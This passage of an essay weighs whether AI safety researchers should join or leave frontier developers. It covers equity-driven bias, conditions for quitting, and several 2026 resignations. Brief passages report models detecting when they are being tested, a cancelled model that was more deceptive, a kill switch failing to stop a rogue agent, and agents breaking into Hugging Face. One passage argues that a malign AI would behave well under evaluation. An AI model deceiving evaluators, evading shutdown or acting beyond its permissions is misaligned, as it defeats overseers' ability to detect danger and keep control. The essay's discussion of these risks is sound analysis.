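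A commenter on Carlsmith's post made this accusation directly, writing that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" yet concludes the opposite. The commenter thought Carlsmith was straining to justify a job he knew "deep down" to be unconscionable. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply disagrees with the critic about how strong the objections are.

The reply is fair, since nobody can know Carlsmith's deepest motives. But the critic also complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working for an international treaty, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. That is a legitimate objection to his argument, and anyone can assess it by comparing the two careers. Carlsmith says that most of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he declines to explain his thinking, so readers have to take his word for the comparison that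 matters most to his decision.

### Why bias weakens testimony but doesn't refute an argument

Suppose an outsider thinks the case for a certain safety job is 50% likely to be sound (all the figures here are invented). A disinterested expert would endorse the case 80% of the time if it were sound and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her endorsement should move the outsider to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80, or 80%.

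A researcher who badly wants the job would endorse the case 98% of the time if it were sound and 70% of the time if it weren't. His endorsement should move the outsider only to

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.70) ≈ 0.58, or 58%.

If the researcher is so biased that he would endorse the case whatever its merits, his endorsement isn't evidence for or against it. An outsider who gave the case a 50% chance of being right should therefore stay at 50%.

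His testimony is much stronger evidence when it goes against his interests. If he rejected the case for the job, the outsider's confidence in that case should drop to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%, compared with 20% if the disinterested expert rejected it. For the same reason, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight than his favourable opinion of the company.

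Parts of the case for staying can be checked without trusting anyone. Given estimates of how dangerous each developer is, for example, we can work out whether competing lowers the risk. But those estimates often come from people inside the companies, who tell us how useful their research is and how seriously their managers take warnings. Carlsmith's intuition that his friends at AI companies are acting rightly is also testimony, and a conflict of interest makes testimony less reliable.

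### The exchange about Carlsmith's shares

Frontier developers pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning company shares that an employee comes to own ("vest") after a set time. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes paying cash instead to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. The shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so these employees could lose huge sums by warning that a model is unsafe.

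Soon after Carlsmith announced his move, a critic put the same point to him and asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The critic was almost certainly Adam Scholl. Carlsmith addressed him as Adam and mentioned the critic's post about how to pay safety evaluators, and Scholl asks Karnofsky a very similar question in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said shares might distort an employee's judgement of the danger, or leave her judgement intact but give her a reason to act against it. He thought the problem was worst among leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He also noted that paying employees in cash instead of shares doesn't remove the problem entirely, since an employee may keep quiet to protect her salary.

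He decided to accept the shares anyway for now, partly because he could donate some of the money. He also gave personal reasons, including security, freedom to choose later jobs, money for his own projects, and help for his family and perhaps for children. He said he would keep thinking about it and talk to colleagues and friends, and that he might give the shares up later.

Carlsmith doesn't mention that waiting exposes him to more bias. By the time he reconsiders, the shares may be worth far more, and he will have spent months among colleagues who also own them, including some of those he means to consult. Someone who worries that money will distort his judgement would do better to commit himself before that happens. Carlsmith has taken a smaller precaution by arranging his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares collapse. This should protect him more from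 the fear of losing his income than from the attraction of a fortune.

His best point is that if the field expected only safety staff to refuse equity, researchers who care about both safety and money would have a new reason to choose capability work. Equity is a large part of total pay, so refusing it means a very large pay cut. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this problem, but only the company can do that.

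One reader of the post claimed that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000, and that Open Philanthropy's fifth-best-paid employee had earned about $184,000 in 2023. He then withdrew the second figure as a guide to Carlsmith's old salary, because it came from a tax filing that covers only one of Open Philanthropy's two legal entities. Neither figure is Carlsmith's pay. In another discussion, a commenter who relied partly on private information wrote that Anthropic's staff had sold $5 billion of shares in a single sale, with each person limited to $10 million. Even if these claims are only roughly right, the sums are large enough to change a person's life.

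### Whether people notice their own bias

Drake Thomas, who according to his profile was on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024, joined the exchange as a shareholder. He wrote that his equity doesn't affect his decisions much. He said that when he argues inside the company for things that would cost it money, he doesn't notice his shares influencing him, and he isn't sure he has ever thought about them while doing so. He added that if the value of his shares did drive his decisions, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes.

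One reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders should find this plausible, but still thought his confidence was justified. His point about taxes doesn't help much either, because a person can drift towards a convenient belief without the deliberate effort that saving tax takes.

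Doctors have shown the same confidence about gifts from drug companies. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors, Michael Steinman and colleagues found that 61% thought the industry's promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Many of the trainees must have considered themselves exceptions, though we can't know which of them were wrong because the survey didn't measure prescribing. An Anthropic employee who feels unaffected by her shares has no better evidence than they had.

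Hardly anyone faces an obvious choice between money and the survival of the human race. Another reader of the exchange thought something must have gone badly wrong already if a person cared more about money. A reply pointed out that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that they will rarely find it obvious that survival depends on a particular decision, and that even honourable people rationalize when the facts are unclear.

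A small bias could change the decision of Person B, the hypothetical researcher who thinks that probably only a halt could prevent catastrophe. If she has no better option, lowering her guess at the harm she would do from 2 in a million to 1 in a million is enough to make her accept a safety job she would otherwise refuse. A large salary could lower her guess that much even if she values human survival above money, and neither she nor her critics could detect the error.

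A person's actions are better evidence of his independence than what he notices about himself. Thomas spent $60 on a copy of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and published it. He also pointed out a clause that lowered his estimate of the power of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and is supposed to hold it to its mission. Someone who only wanted to protect his shares would have kept the document to himself. This is decent evidence that Thomas will publish awkward facts about Anthropic, though admitting that his own job does harm would be much harder.

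### Giving the money away

Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity and expects to donate most of the rest, which might seem to remove the bias. He says that Anthropic adds three dollars to every dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar to every dollar that later employees give, on up to a quarter. He wasn't sure which details he was allowed to share. A critic of the company wrote separately that it had advertised the three-to-one match in public, which supports that figure, but the one-to-one figure comes only from Thomas.

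On these terms, a donor can have more at stake in the share price than an employee who keeps all their shares. Suppose an employee has shares worth $4 million and the company also makes its contribution in shares.

| What she does | She keeps | Charities get | Her loss if the shares halve | Charities' loss if the shares halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donates nothing | $4 million | Nothing | $2 million | Nothing |
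| Donates a quarter, matched one to one | $3 million | $2 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Donates half, matched three to one | $2 million | $8 million | $1 million | $4 million |

If she values a charity's dollar as much as her own, the most generous option raises her total stake from $4 million to $10 million. Her motive is much better than greed, but it still gives her a reason to hope that a dangerous-looking test result is a false alarm. This bias may even be harder to notice, because she can feel that she is protecting sick children rather than her own wealth.

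Thomas concedes that money he has pledged to charity is still a source of bias, but argues that his own shares hardly add to it because other employees with similar values own vastly more. Even if he owned nothing, he says, he would have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially. This is a good defence of his decision to accept shares, but it makes the wider problem look worse. If he is right, an employee who turned down all her equity to avoid bias would still want the share price to rise so that her colleagues could donate more.

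Wealth also brings influence over other people's work. In *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a commenter tells Karnofsky that money is power "even if - especially if! - you plan to give it away". Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. Scholl guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that his wife didn't currently plan to sell all of her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

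He apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict of interest and didn't claim to be immune to it, but he objected to people inferring from his marriage that he must agree with Anthropic on a specific issue. He's right, because knowing about a conflict of interest gives a reader reason to check his arguments more carefully but doesn't show what he believes or whether his reasons are good.

### Colleagues, status and secrets

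Thomas thinks money is a tiny part of what biases him. He lists other sources of bias, including his social environment, a stable and high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of having inside information. He guesses that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as holding equity does.

If colleagues are a stronger source of bias than equity, paying safety staff in cash would fix the smaller problem, which would still be worth fixing. One reader sensibly concluded that an employee should turn down the equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people she spends her time with.

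Most workers face some of this pressure. Joshi observes in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind* that the best way to advance in a career often involves not "rocking the boat" too much. A pessimist at a frontier developer faces more of it, because saying that the company should stop means telling her friends that their work endangers everyone. She might avoid the conversation for years, which will be easier if she comes to think there is nothing she needs to say.

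Carlsmith expected his colleagues to influence him and described people as "quite epistemically permeable". He had heard complaints that Anthropic's culture suffers from groupthink and from overconfidence about how far the company will put safety before profit, and he planned to judge for himself once he was there. He also planned to stay in touch with people who held a variety of views. But he refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right.

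That refusal is reasonable, but if his views do change, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he learned from his colleagues or absorbed their assumptions. His years of public writing help, because anyone can compare his later views with his earlier ones and look at what new reasons he gives. So far he has shown little sign of softening on regulation. In March 2026 he called for laws far stricter than any Anthropic now has to obey.

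Secrets make such comparisons harder. An employee who knows things that outsiders don't can dismiss a critic as uninformed, and sometimes she will be right. But the critic can't tell when she is, and after dismissing enough critics this way, the employee may stop listening properly to anyone outside the company.

Thomas plausibly explains how a company could go wrong in this way without anyone lying. He thinks it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders are deceiving the staff about their aims, partly because so many employees are the sort of people who quit OpenAI in protest. He worries more that well-meaning leaders have biased beliefs about what would be best for the mission, or report things selectively without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Even honest employees who rely on those reports would pick up the bias.

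Coxon may have seen an example. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh noticed the same low opinion of rivals in himself, and an employee can pick it up from colleagues without thinking about her shares.

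Hopeful people would be overrepresented at a developer even if colleagues never influenced each other. Imagine 100 researchers who are hopeful about safety work inside companies and 100 who doubt it. If 40 of the hopeful and 10 of the doubtful take jobs at a developer, 80% of its safety staff are hopeful from the start. If 5% of the hopeful and 20% of the doubtful then leave each year, about 34 hopeful researchers and 5 doubtful ones remain after three years, so 87% are hopeful. A hopeful member of the team will find that nearly everyone there agrees with her, although the wider field is evenly split and none of her colleagues has changed their mind.

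Critics can accidentally add to the pressure to underestimate the risk. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, a note on a personal website, calls it a mistake to have attacked Amodei for building superintelligence while putting the chance of catastrophe at around 25%. If people punish someone because his actions don't fit his true beliefs, he can avoid the punishment by adopting false ones. A researcher who is tired of hearing that she can't really believe in a 20% risk may resign, but she may find it easier to decide that the risk is only 2%. So it's better to press researchers who stay on their reasons than to mock them for admitting the danger.

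### The interests of people outside

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. In November 2026 the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked him on stage why he hadn't given them up.

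NDTV reports that Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". He accepted that giving up the shares might make his warnings more persuasive, and said he would donate the money if he thought doing so would change anything. When Reich kept pressing, Coxon suggested that he could stop asking the question, then admitted that this was a dodge.

The exchange makes Coxon look bad, but it gives little reason to discount his warnings. The slowdown he wants would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares, so he is arguing against his financial interest. He attacked both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, and said that staff at OpenAI took the danger less seriously, which weakens any suspicion that he attacked Anthropic for financial gain. The shares would be a much better reason for doubt if he were telling people that OpenAI was safe. He hasn't disclosed how much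 they are worth.

Coxon's reason for not donating deserves more suspicion. He believes that donating his shares would change nothing, which gives him a reason to keep the money. Thomas also has a Convenient belief, since thinking that donations from AI shares can do a great deal of good gives him a reason to accept the shares. One of them may well be right, but each man's view suits what he has done with his equity, so the fact that he holds it is weak evidence that it is true.

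Having an audience can also bias people who leave. Coxon became famous for walking out, so he has an interest in continuing to think he was right to. But in the same conversation with Reich, he said he wasn't sure he had made the right decision and hadn't ruled out going back. The admission is probably sincere, because it weakens the story that made him famous.

Researchers who refuse these jobs and work at non-profits need donors, and more and more of those donors may be employees of frontier developers. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's staff could shape which outside groups survive without anyone directing it, because donors who share colleagues, information and a financial interest in the company will tend to like similar projects. The post raises the objection that employees of drug companies donate to groups that criticise the industry, and replies that donors only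 have to agree enough for the effect to show in total donations. It is not yet known whether donors at Anthropic will agree that much.

The donations could be very large. One commenter made a rough estimate when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation. He assumed that founders and staff own 30% of the company, that half of this has vested, and that a fifth of employees donate a fifth of their shares over four years. That comes to $90 million a year before any matching. At the $2 trillion valuation reported for the planned stock market listing, the same assumptions give $3 billion a year. The true figure would be lower if new investors have diluted the staff's stake, but the prospect of such donations would still make the director of a small safety charity hesitate to call for Anthropic to close.

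Refusers who campaign for a halt have a different incentive, which is to stay pessimistic because their supporters expect it. If alignment turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, they would have to disown the book they are best known for. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before the book, so its success can't explain why he first believed in the danger, but it could make him slower to change his mind. Similarly, Hubinger was a pessimist before he worked at Anthropic, but his job could make him slower to conclude that he should leave.

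## Conditions for leaving, and the pessimists who left

A researcher can guard against that slowness by deciding, before she starts, what would make her leave. Other people can then check whether it has happened, and she will find it harder to explain away each bad sign. If she can't think of anything that would make her leave, her reasons for staying probably don't depend much on what the company does or on whether her work helps.

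Being willing to quit also makes the job a better bet in the first place. Take someone who thinks a job is equally likely to help or to harm. If it helps, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 per million in each year she does it, and if it harms, it raises the risk by 6 (the figures are invented). She plans to stay four years and would otherwise do something irrelevant to AI. If she stays whatever she learns, the expected reduction in risk, per million, is

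0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 24 = −2,

so she shouldn't take the job. If she can tell after a year that the job is harmful, and leaves, it is

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 6 = 7.

On these figures, the job is worth taking if she has more than a 22% chance of recognising the harm after a year and acting on it. A large salary and admiring colleagues reduce that chance.

Carlsmith presented his move partly as a trial. He found the idea that Anthropic was the best place for him plausible enough to be worth "getting more direct data on". A trial is a good reason to take a job only for someone who would leave if it went badly, so his case for joining depends partly on his conditions for leaving.

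Stating a condition doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep to it. Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, then dropped the promise in February 2026. Because the promise was public, people could see the company drop it, and critics have held the change against it since. A researcher who sets a condition only in private can abandon it without anyone else knowing, and perhaps without noticing it herself.

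### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith's most concrete condition is about his writing. If he can't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. In March 2026 he called for laws that would bind Anthropic, his employer, which suggests that he was still free to write then. Outsiders can count his essays but can't tell how many he wanted to write, and he might publish little in a given year only because he was busy. Anthropic could also become much more dangerous without triggering the condition, as long as it let him publish whatever he liked.

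He thinks that if he leaves, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because of the ethics of working at an AI company. He keeps his thinking about the alternatives private, so nobody else can check this condition. If his work on Claude's spec is a poor fit, he might move within the company to studying how AI could cause a catastrophe, the welfare of AI models, or ways to automate alignment research. So he might well stay even if his main reason for joining failed.

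Finally, if he concludes that working at Anthropic is a mistake, he aspires "to simply admit that I messed up, and to leave," but he doesn't say here what would convince him. He also hopes to let his views change without defensiveness, though he will spend only limited energy on reopening the question. Some limit is reasonable, since it is hard to do a job well while constantly reconsidering whether to keep it. Still, he could easily have set a fixed date to review the decision with a sceptical friend outside the company.

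He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic itself should drop out of the race on its own and switch to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He doesn't say in his post how anyone would recognise that time, and a reader asked him for the conditions.

He also does not say that he would resign if he thought Anthropic should quit the race and it carried on. This matters because he thinks a particular job can be worth doing even at a company that does more harm than good, so by his own reasoning he might stay. That belief makes his decision harder to criticise, but it also makes the company's conduct less likely to change his mind.

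### When Karnofsky would stop

Before interviewing Karnofsky in 2025, Rob Wiblin asked people on Twitter for questions. The most popular question, by a wide margin, was how capable Anthropic's AI would have to become before the company halted development and called on others to do the same. Karnofsky described what he would do if he were running such a company, and did not try to match Anthropic's policy.

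He said no level of capability would settle the question. If he had an extremely capable AI and a strong case that it wasn't trying to take over and would do more good than harm, he would see no good reason to pause. But if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say "I don't want to be a part of this", and his company would do safety research instead.

In the grey area between these cases, an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody is sure. He would then ask what a pause could achieve, consulting his policy team and people who knew staff at other companies. He would be more inclined to pause if announcing it would lead to serious regulation or persuade rivals to stop too, and less inclined if people would laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race. He didn't think he could promise in advance to stop when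 a model passed some test.

The clear case may be hard to recognise. Coxon told Axios that today's models detect when people are testing them and reason about it. A malign AI capable enough to cause unlimited harm would have good reason to behave well in tests, so the developer would be most likely to miss the warning signs when the danger was greatest. Karnofsky's condition would mostly be met by malign systems that were bad at hiding their malice.

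A cautious company is therefore much more likely to be in the grey area. It would have to guess how others would react before announcing anything, and it would lose money by guessing that they would follow. Its leaders could keep deciding every few months that a pause would achieve little yet.

Even so, Karnofsky's test implies that rivals' promises, changes in the law and public concern should all affect the decision, and outsiders can observe all three. A critic could point to them and argue that the excuse for continuing no longer holds.

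### Whether the events of 2026 met any condition

The events that came closest to Karnofsky's clear case were at OpenAI. The company cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's head of safety systems reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that in another incident, a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Both incidents happened after the swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face.

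In all these cases, models did things their developers didn't want. But an agent that breaks rules during a test may do so only to get a good score, and probably none of these systems could have caused unlimited harm. Karnofsky could reasonably say that his clear condition had not been met. His position would be weaker if he couldn't say how much worse the signs would have to get.

Anthropic still rated the risks from its models as low in August, though with less confidence than before, so Karnofsky might also deny that they had reached the grey area. But the political situation, the other half of his test, has changed a lot since he gave his answer in July 2025, when he could easily imagine rivals laughing at a pause. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several rival developers had spoken in favour of slowing down, and OpenAI had itself paused some training. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia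 supplies most of the chips, disagreed and called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, a pause by Anthropic would probably achieve more now than in 2025. If a model in the grey area appears in 2027, Karnofsky's test will favour stopping more strongly than it did in July 2025.

| Condition | Who could tell | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith can't write as he wants | Mainly Carlsmith | No public sign of it |
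| Carlsmith could do better work elsewhere | Carlsmith | Unknown |
| Carlsmith concludes that joining was a mistake | Carlsmith, until he says so | No public sign of it |
| Anthropic should leave the race (Carlsmith) | Unclear, because he gives no test | Impossible to judge |
| A very dangerous AI shows signs of malign intent (Karnofsky) | The developer's staff, unless the AI hides it | Probably not met; OpenAI's incidents came closest |
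| The danger is uncertain and a pause would achieve a lot (Karnofsky) | Staff for the danger, anyone for the politics | Politics more favourable than in 2025; danger disputed |

An employee who stays could set a much more specific condition for leaving. Coxon accuses Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). An employee could promise to resign if the company let AI systems design most of a new model before independent evaluators had published their view of the risks. It would be possible to date that event, and it bears directly on the danger Hubinger fears most.

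More specific conditions for leaving might also influence the company. Coxon told an audience at Stanford that developers "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving en masse, NDTV reports. If he is right, fear of losing staff already affects what the companies say, and they might change their behavior if hundreds of employees announced a shared condition for leaving.

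### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a thread on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He gave no probability of his own. He added that executives and senior researchers often choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

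He then discussed why they keep building. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack". In his view, anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry needs extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He thought there might be one, because the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American developers more viable. But he thought preventing a global race might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

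This is a good argument about the burden of proof, and Anthropic's leaders ought to answer it. Its implications are less clear for an employee, who doesn't decide whether the company races. Coxon urged researchers to call for different conditions rather than put their heads down because "it’s happening anyway". They can do that without resigning, and hundreds of his colleagues had called for different conditions in July while keeping their jobs. So his thread is a stronger argument against keeping quiet than against having the job.

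Coxon told Axios that he finally quit because of the combination of models that are getting harder to monitor and the pressure to win. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Others have left because of something their employer had already done. As a pretraining researcher, he also had little safety work to give up. He said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

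### Benton and the value of outside work

Joe Benton backed Coxon's account after leaving Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join the independent evaluator METR. He had meant to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to publish his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) on 11 September.

Benton's view of the danger sounds much like that of Hubinger, his former manager, whose sincerity he vouches for. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than anyone alive may exist within a couple of years, and that humanity "may not survive this transition". He also thinks competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

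Unlike the others, Benton thinks efforts to control the pace of AI progress lack political will and legal cover, since companies that agreed to hold back together might break antitrust law. He is optimistic that people can build the technical tools, but he doubts that the political will can appear "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A developer could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check whether they follow adequate safety rules.

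Benton's case offers the best comparison between a stayer and a leaver, because he and Hubinger both worked on safety at Anthropic and both feared extinction. The simplest explanation for their different choices is that Benton now expects more from work outside the company. Nothing he has published suggests that he thought his research was useless or that Anthropic was unusually bad.

A weak point in the decision is that METR can inspect only what the companies let it see. It could investigate the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI only because the company agreed. Benton would presumably reply that someone has to show such checks are possible before governments will require them. His time at Anthropic should help him at METR, because he knows what a safety team can see and what would be easy to leave out of a report. Someone could think he was right both to join Anthropic and to leave.

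### Losing confidence in the employer

Zarkesh, who quit at about the same time as Benton, had a more damning reason. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In his letter, which he published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he criticizes the company's effect on the race and says little about extinction.

Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a reason Anthropic seemed to need before it would risk falling behind. One of his examples is the company's promise to business customers not to store their data. Anthropic had decided to drop the promise and then brought it back, and he considers the reversal a case of a safety policy giving way to competition. Even so, he doesn't question Amodei's motives.

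Zarkesh's doubts gave him more reason to question his job than they would have given Benton. His research and infrastructure work mostly helped Anthropic do whatever it was going to do, so if the company's overall effect was bad, his own probably was too. A safety researcher with the same doubts could still argue that her own role helped.

He says this conclusion was hard to reach, writing that people who see themselves as altruists find it "extraordinarily uncomfortable" to consider that their work may do harm. He became much surer after he left, through hundreds of conversations with people at other developers, safety researchers and journalists. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Sam Altman, and he urges his former colleagues to talk to the rest of the industry.

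His advice is good, whatever biases those conversations had, and an employee can follow it without resigning. If a month of talking to rivals and critics would change her mind about her job, she should want to know that before she stays another year.

People began leaving OpenAI over a loss of trust much earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they already owned. Kokotajlo refused and told a journalist about the practice, which the company had kept secret for years. Employees received the agreement only when they left, so leaving gave him something important to reveal. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit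 that forecasts AI progress.

The following month Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, resigned and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". More than two years later, another senior member of OpenAI's safety staff made a similar complaint.

### Two exits that were mainly about something else

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company around the end of September 2026. He explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He thinks OpenAI relies on optimism that it can fix problems as they arise, and should instead run more like a nuclear power plant or a busy airport, with layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He also wants new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is looking.

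Extinction risk wasn't Robinson's main reason for leaving. Zvi describes him as not very worried about it, and Joshua Achiam, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, says he didn't arrive with fixed opinions on the subject. Robinson does take loss of control seriously. He calls OpenAI "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than we are", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. But his complaint about the culture would be just as strong if the worst possible accident killed a thousand people rather than everyone.

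His case helps show whether insiders can change a company, because he had about as much formal influence as an employee below the top can have. He helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In September, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson*, he wrote that OpenAI was changing by the day, but that he didn't know "whether we are changing fast enough". Within weeks he had decided that it wasn't. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change in thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. He now thinks stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside.

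OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had cancelled a release that same week. Robinson might answer that companies that fix problems as they arise end up cancelling bad models at the last minute. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. He didn't announce a new employer.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he gave no specific reason but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. His letter was about several crises, not only AI, and he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026).

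Counting Sharma as a pessimist who quit over extinction would be a mistake. He may be a pessimist, but his letter doesn't establish it. He described pressure to "set aside what matters most", which suggests that he no longer thought the role was right for him. Someone mainly trying to prevent human extinction would probably have chosen a next step more relevant to that goal, though an exhausted person might reasonably choose to rest.

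### Coxon's doubts

On 9 November, two months after resigning, Coxon told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. NDTV reports that he thought he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He said he was confused about the whole situation and might go back.

Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, was comparing his resignation with a job he had never held. He didn't say that he should have stayed in pretraining. His doubt therefore supports people like Hubinger, but it doesn't justify a frightened engineer in continuing to make models stronger. It does suggest that such an engineer should ask for a transfer before resigning. Later that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic was reassigning capability engineers to safety teams, which shows that such transfers are possible.

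Ten days after the talk, Coxon sounded more settled. Outside Anthropic's headquarters, on the day its shares began trading, he told the news agency AFP that safety research would be his ideal job, but that there was too little time left for it. He said that AI was now a political problem and that only political action would slow the companies down. If he's right about the time, staying to do safety research would have achieved little, and he had little reason for his earlier doubt. He planned to work for a non-profit. The Standard says he was considering AI safety research there, while the French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), says he was considering research on forecasting the future, which fits his other remarks better. By then he had also pledged the proceeds of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations.

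Coxon's resignation probably did more than a few years of his research would have. It reached a huge audience and drew public support from Hubinger, Marks and Benton. Zvi calls it the tipping point after which many others spoke up. But Coxon was "very surprised by everything", so he can't have left because he expected this response. The next person to resign shouldn't count on it either. By October, Robinson was already apologizing at the start of his essay that resigning from an AI company and warning the world had become "something of a cliché".

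| Person and role | Left | Was extinction risk the main reason? | What seems to have changed most | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Yes, broadly | Trust in the employer | Forecasting AI progress at a non-profit |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | No; gave no specific reason | Value of the role to him | Studying poetry |
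| Joe Benton, safety researcher, Anthropic | End of August 2026 | Yes | Value of outside work | METR |
| Shaya Zarkesh, research infrastructure lead, Anthropic | About the end of August 2026 | Indirectly, through the race | Trust in the employer | None announced |
| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | Yes | Sense that the danger was growing, and hope for coordination | Planned non-profit work |
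| David Robinson, lead on safety reports, OpenAI | About the end of September 2026 | No | Trust in the employer | None announced |

Only Coxon comes close to saying that he left because the risk of extinction had risen, and even he gave no figures. This is roughly what we should expect if people choose jobs less by the total risk than by how the job and its alternatives would affect that risk. A researcher who plans to leave once her p(doom) reaches some number is probably using the wrong criterion.

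### What a few exits can show

Some people who understand the danger from inside still decide to leave, including Benton, who understood it about as well as anyone. Leaving doesn't always make people surer that they were right. Those who left have also provided information that is useful whatever one thinks of their decisions, such as Kokotajlo's account of the secret agreements.

The cases of Benton, Coxon, Sharma and Zarkesh can't show what most of Anthropic's staff think. The company had about 5,300 employees when it filed to list its shares, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. The four are fewer than one in a thousand of those employees, while more than 500 staff signed the July letter. Other people must have left without saying why publicly, and they may have been just as frightened or may have left for unrelated reasons.

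Press coverage can also make the exits look more alike than they are. Mint listed Robinson with other senior people who had left OpenAI in 2026, including the chief revenue officer and chief marketing officer. Tech Brew reported Sharma's departure alongside that of Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Someone who counts headlines about departures will greatly overestimate how many people have quit because they expect a catastrophe.

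The small number of exits doesn't show that the stayers are right, either. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, and he thinks this is partly why so few have seen it as he now does. The company had about 1,000 employees in November 2024, so at least four-fifths of the 5,300 had been there for two years or less. Many had shares that hadn't vested or that they couldn't easily sell. People might stay because the work is obviously worthwhile, or because they are new and waiting for their shares to make them rich, and exits would be rare in either case.

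The stock market listing in November 2026, which made most of Coxon's former colleagues multimillionaires according to Boursorama, should help to tell these explanations apart. If doubters stayed for the money, more of them should leave once they can sell their shares. But people who have just become rich leave for many reasons, so what they say when they leave, and whether they go to work on the problem they said they were worried about, will matter more than how many leave.

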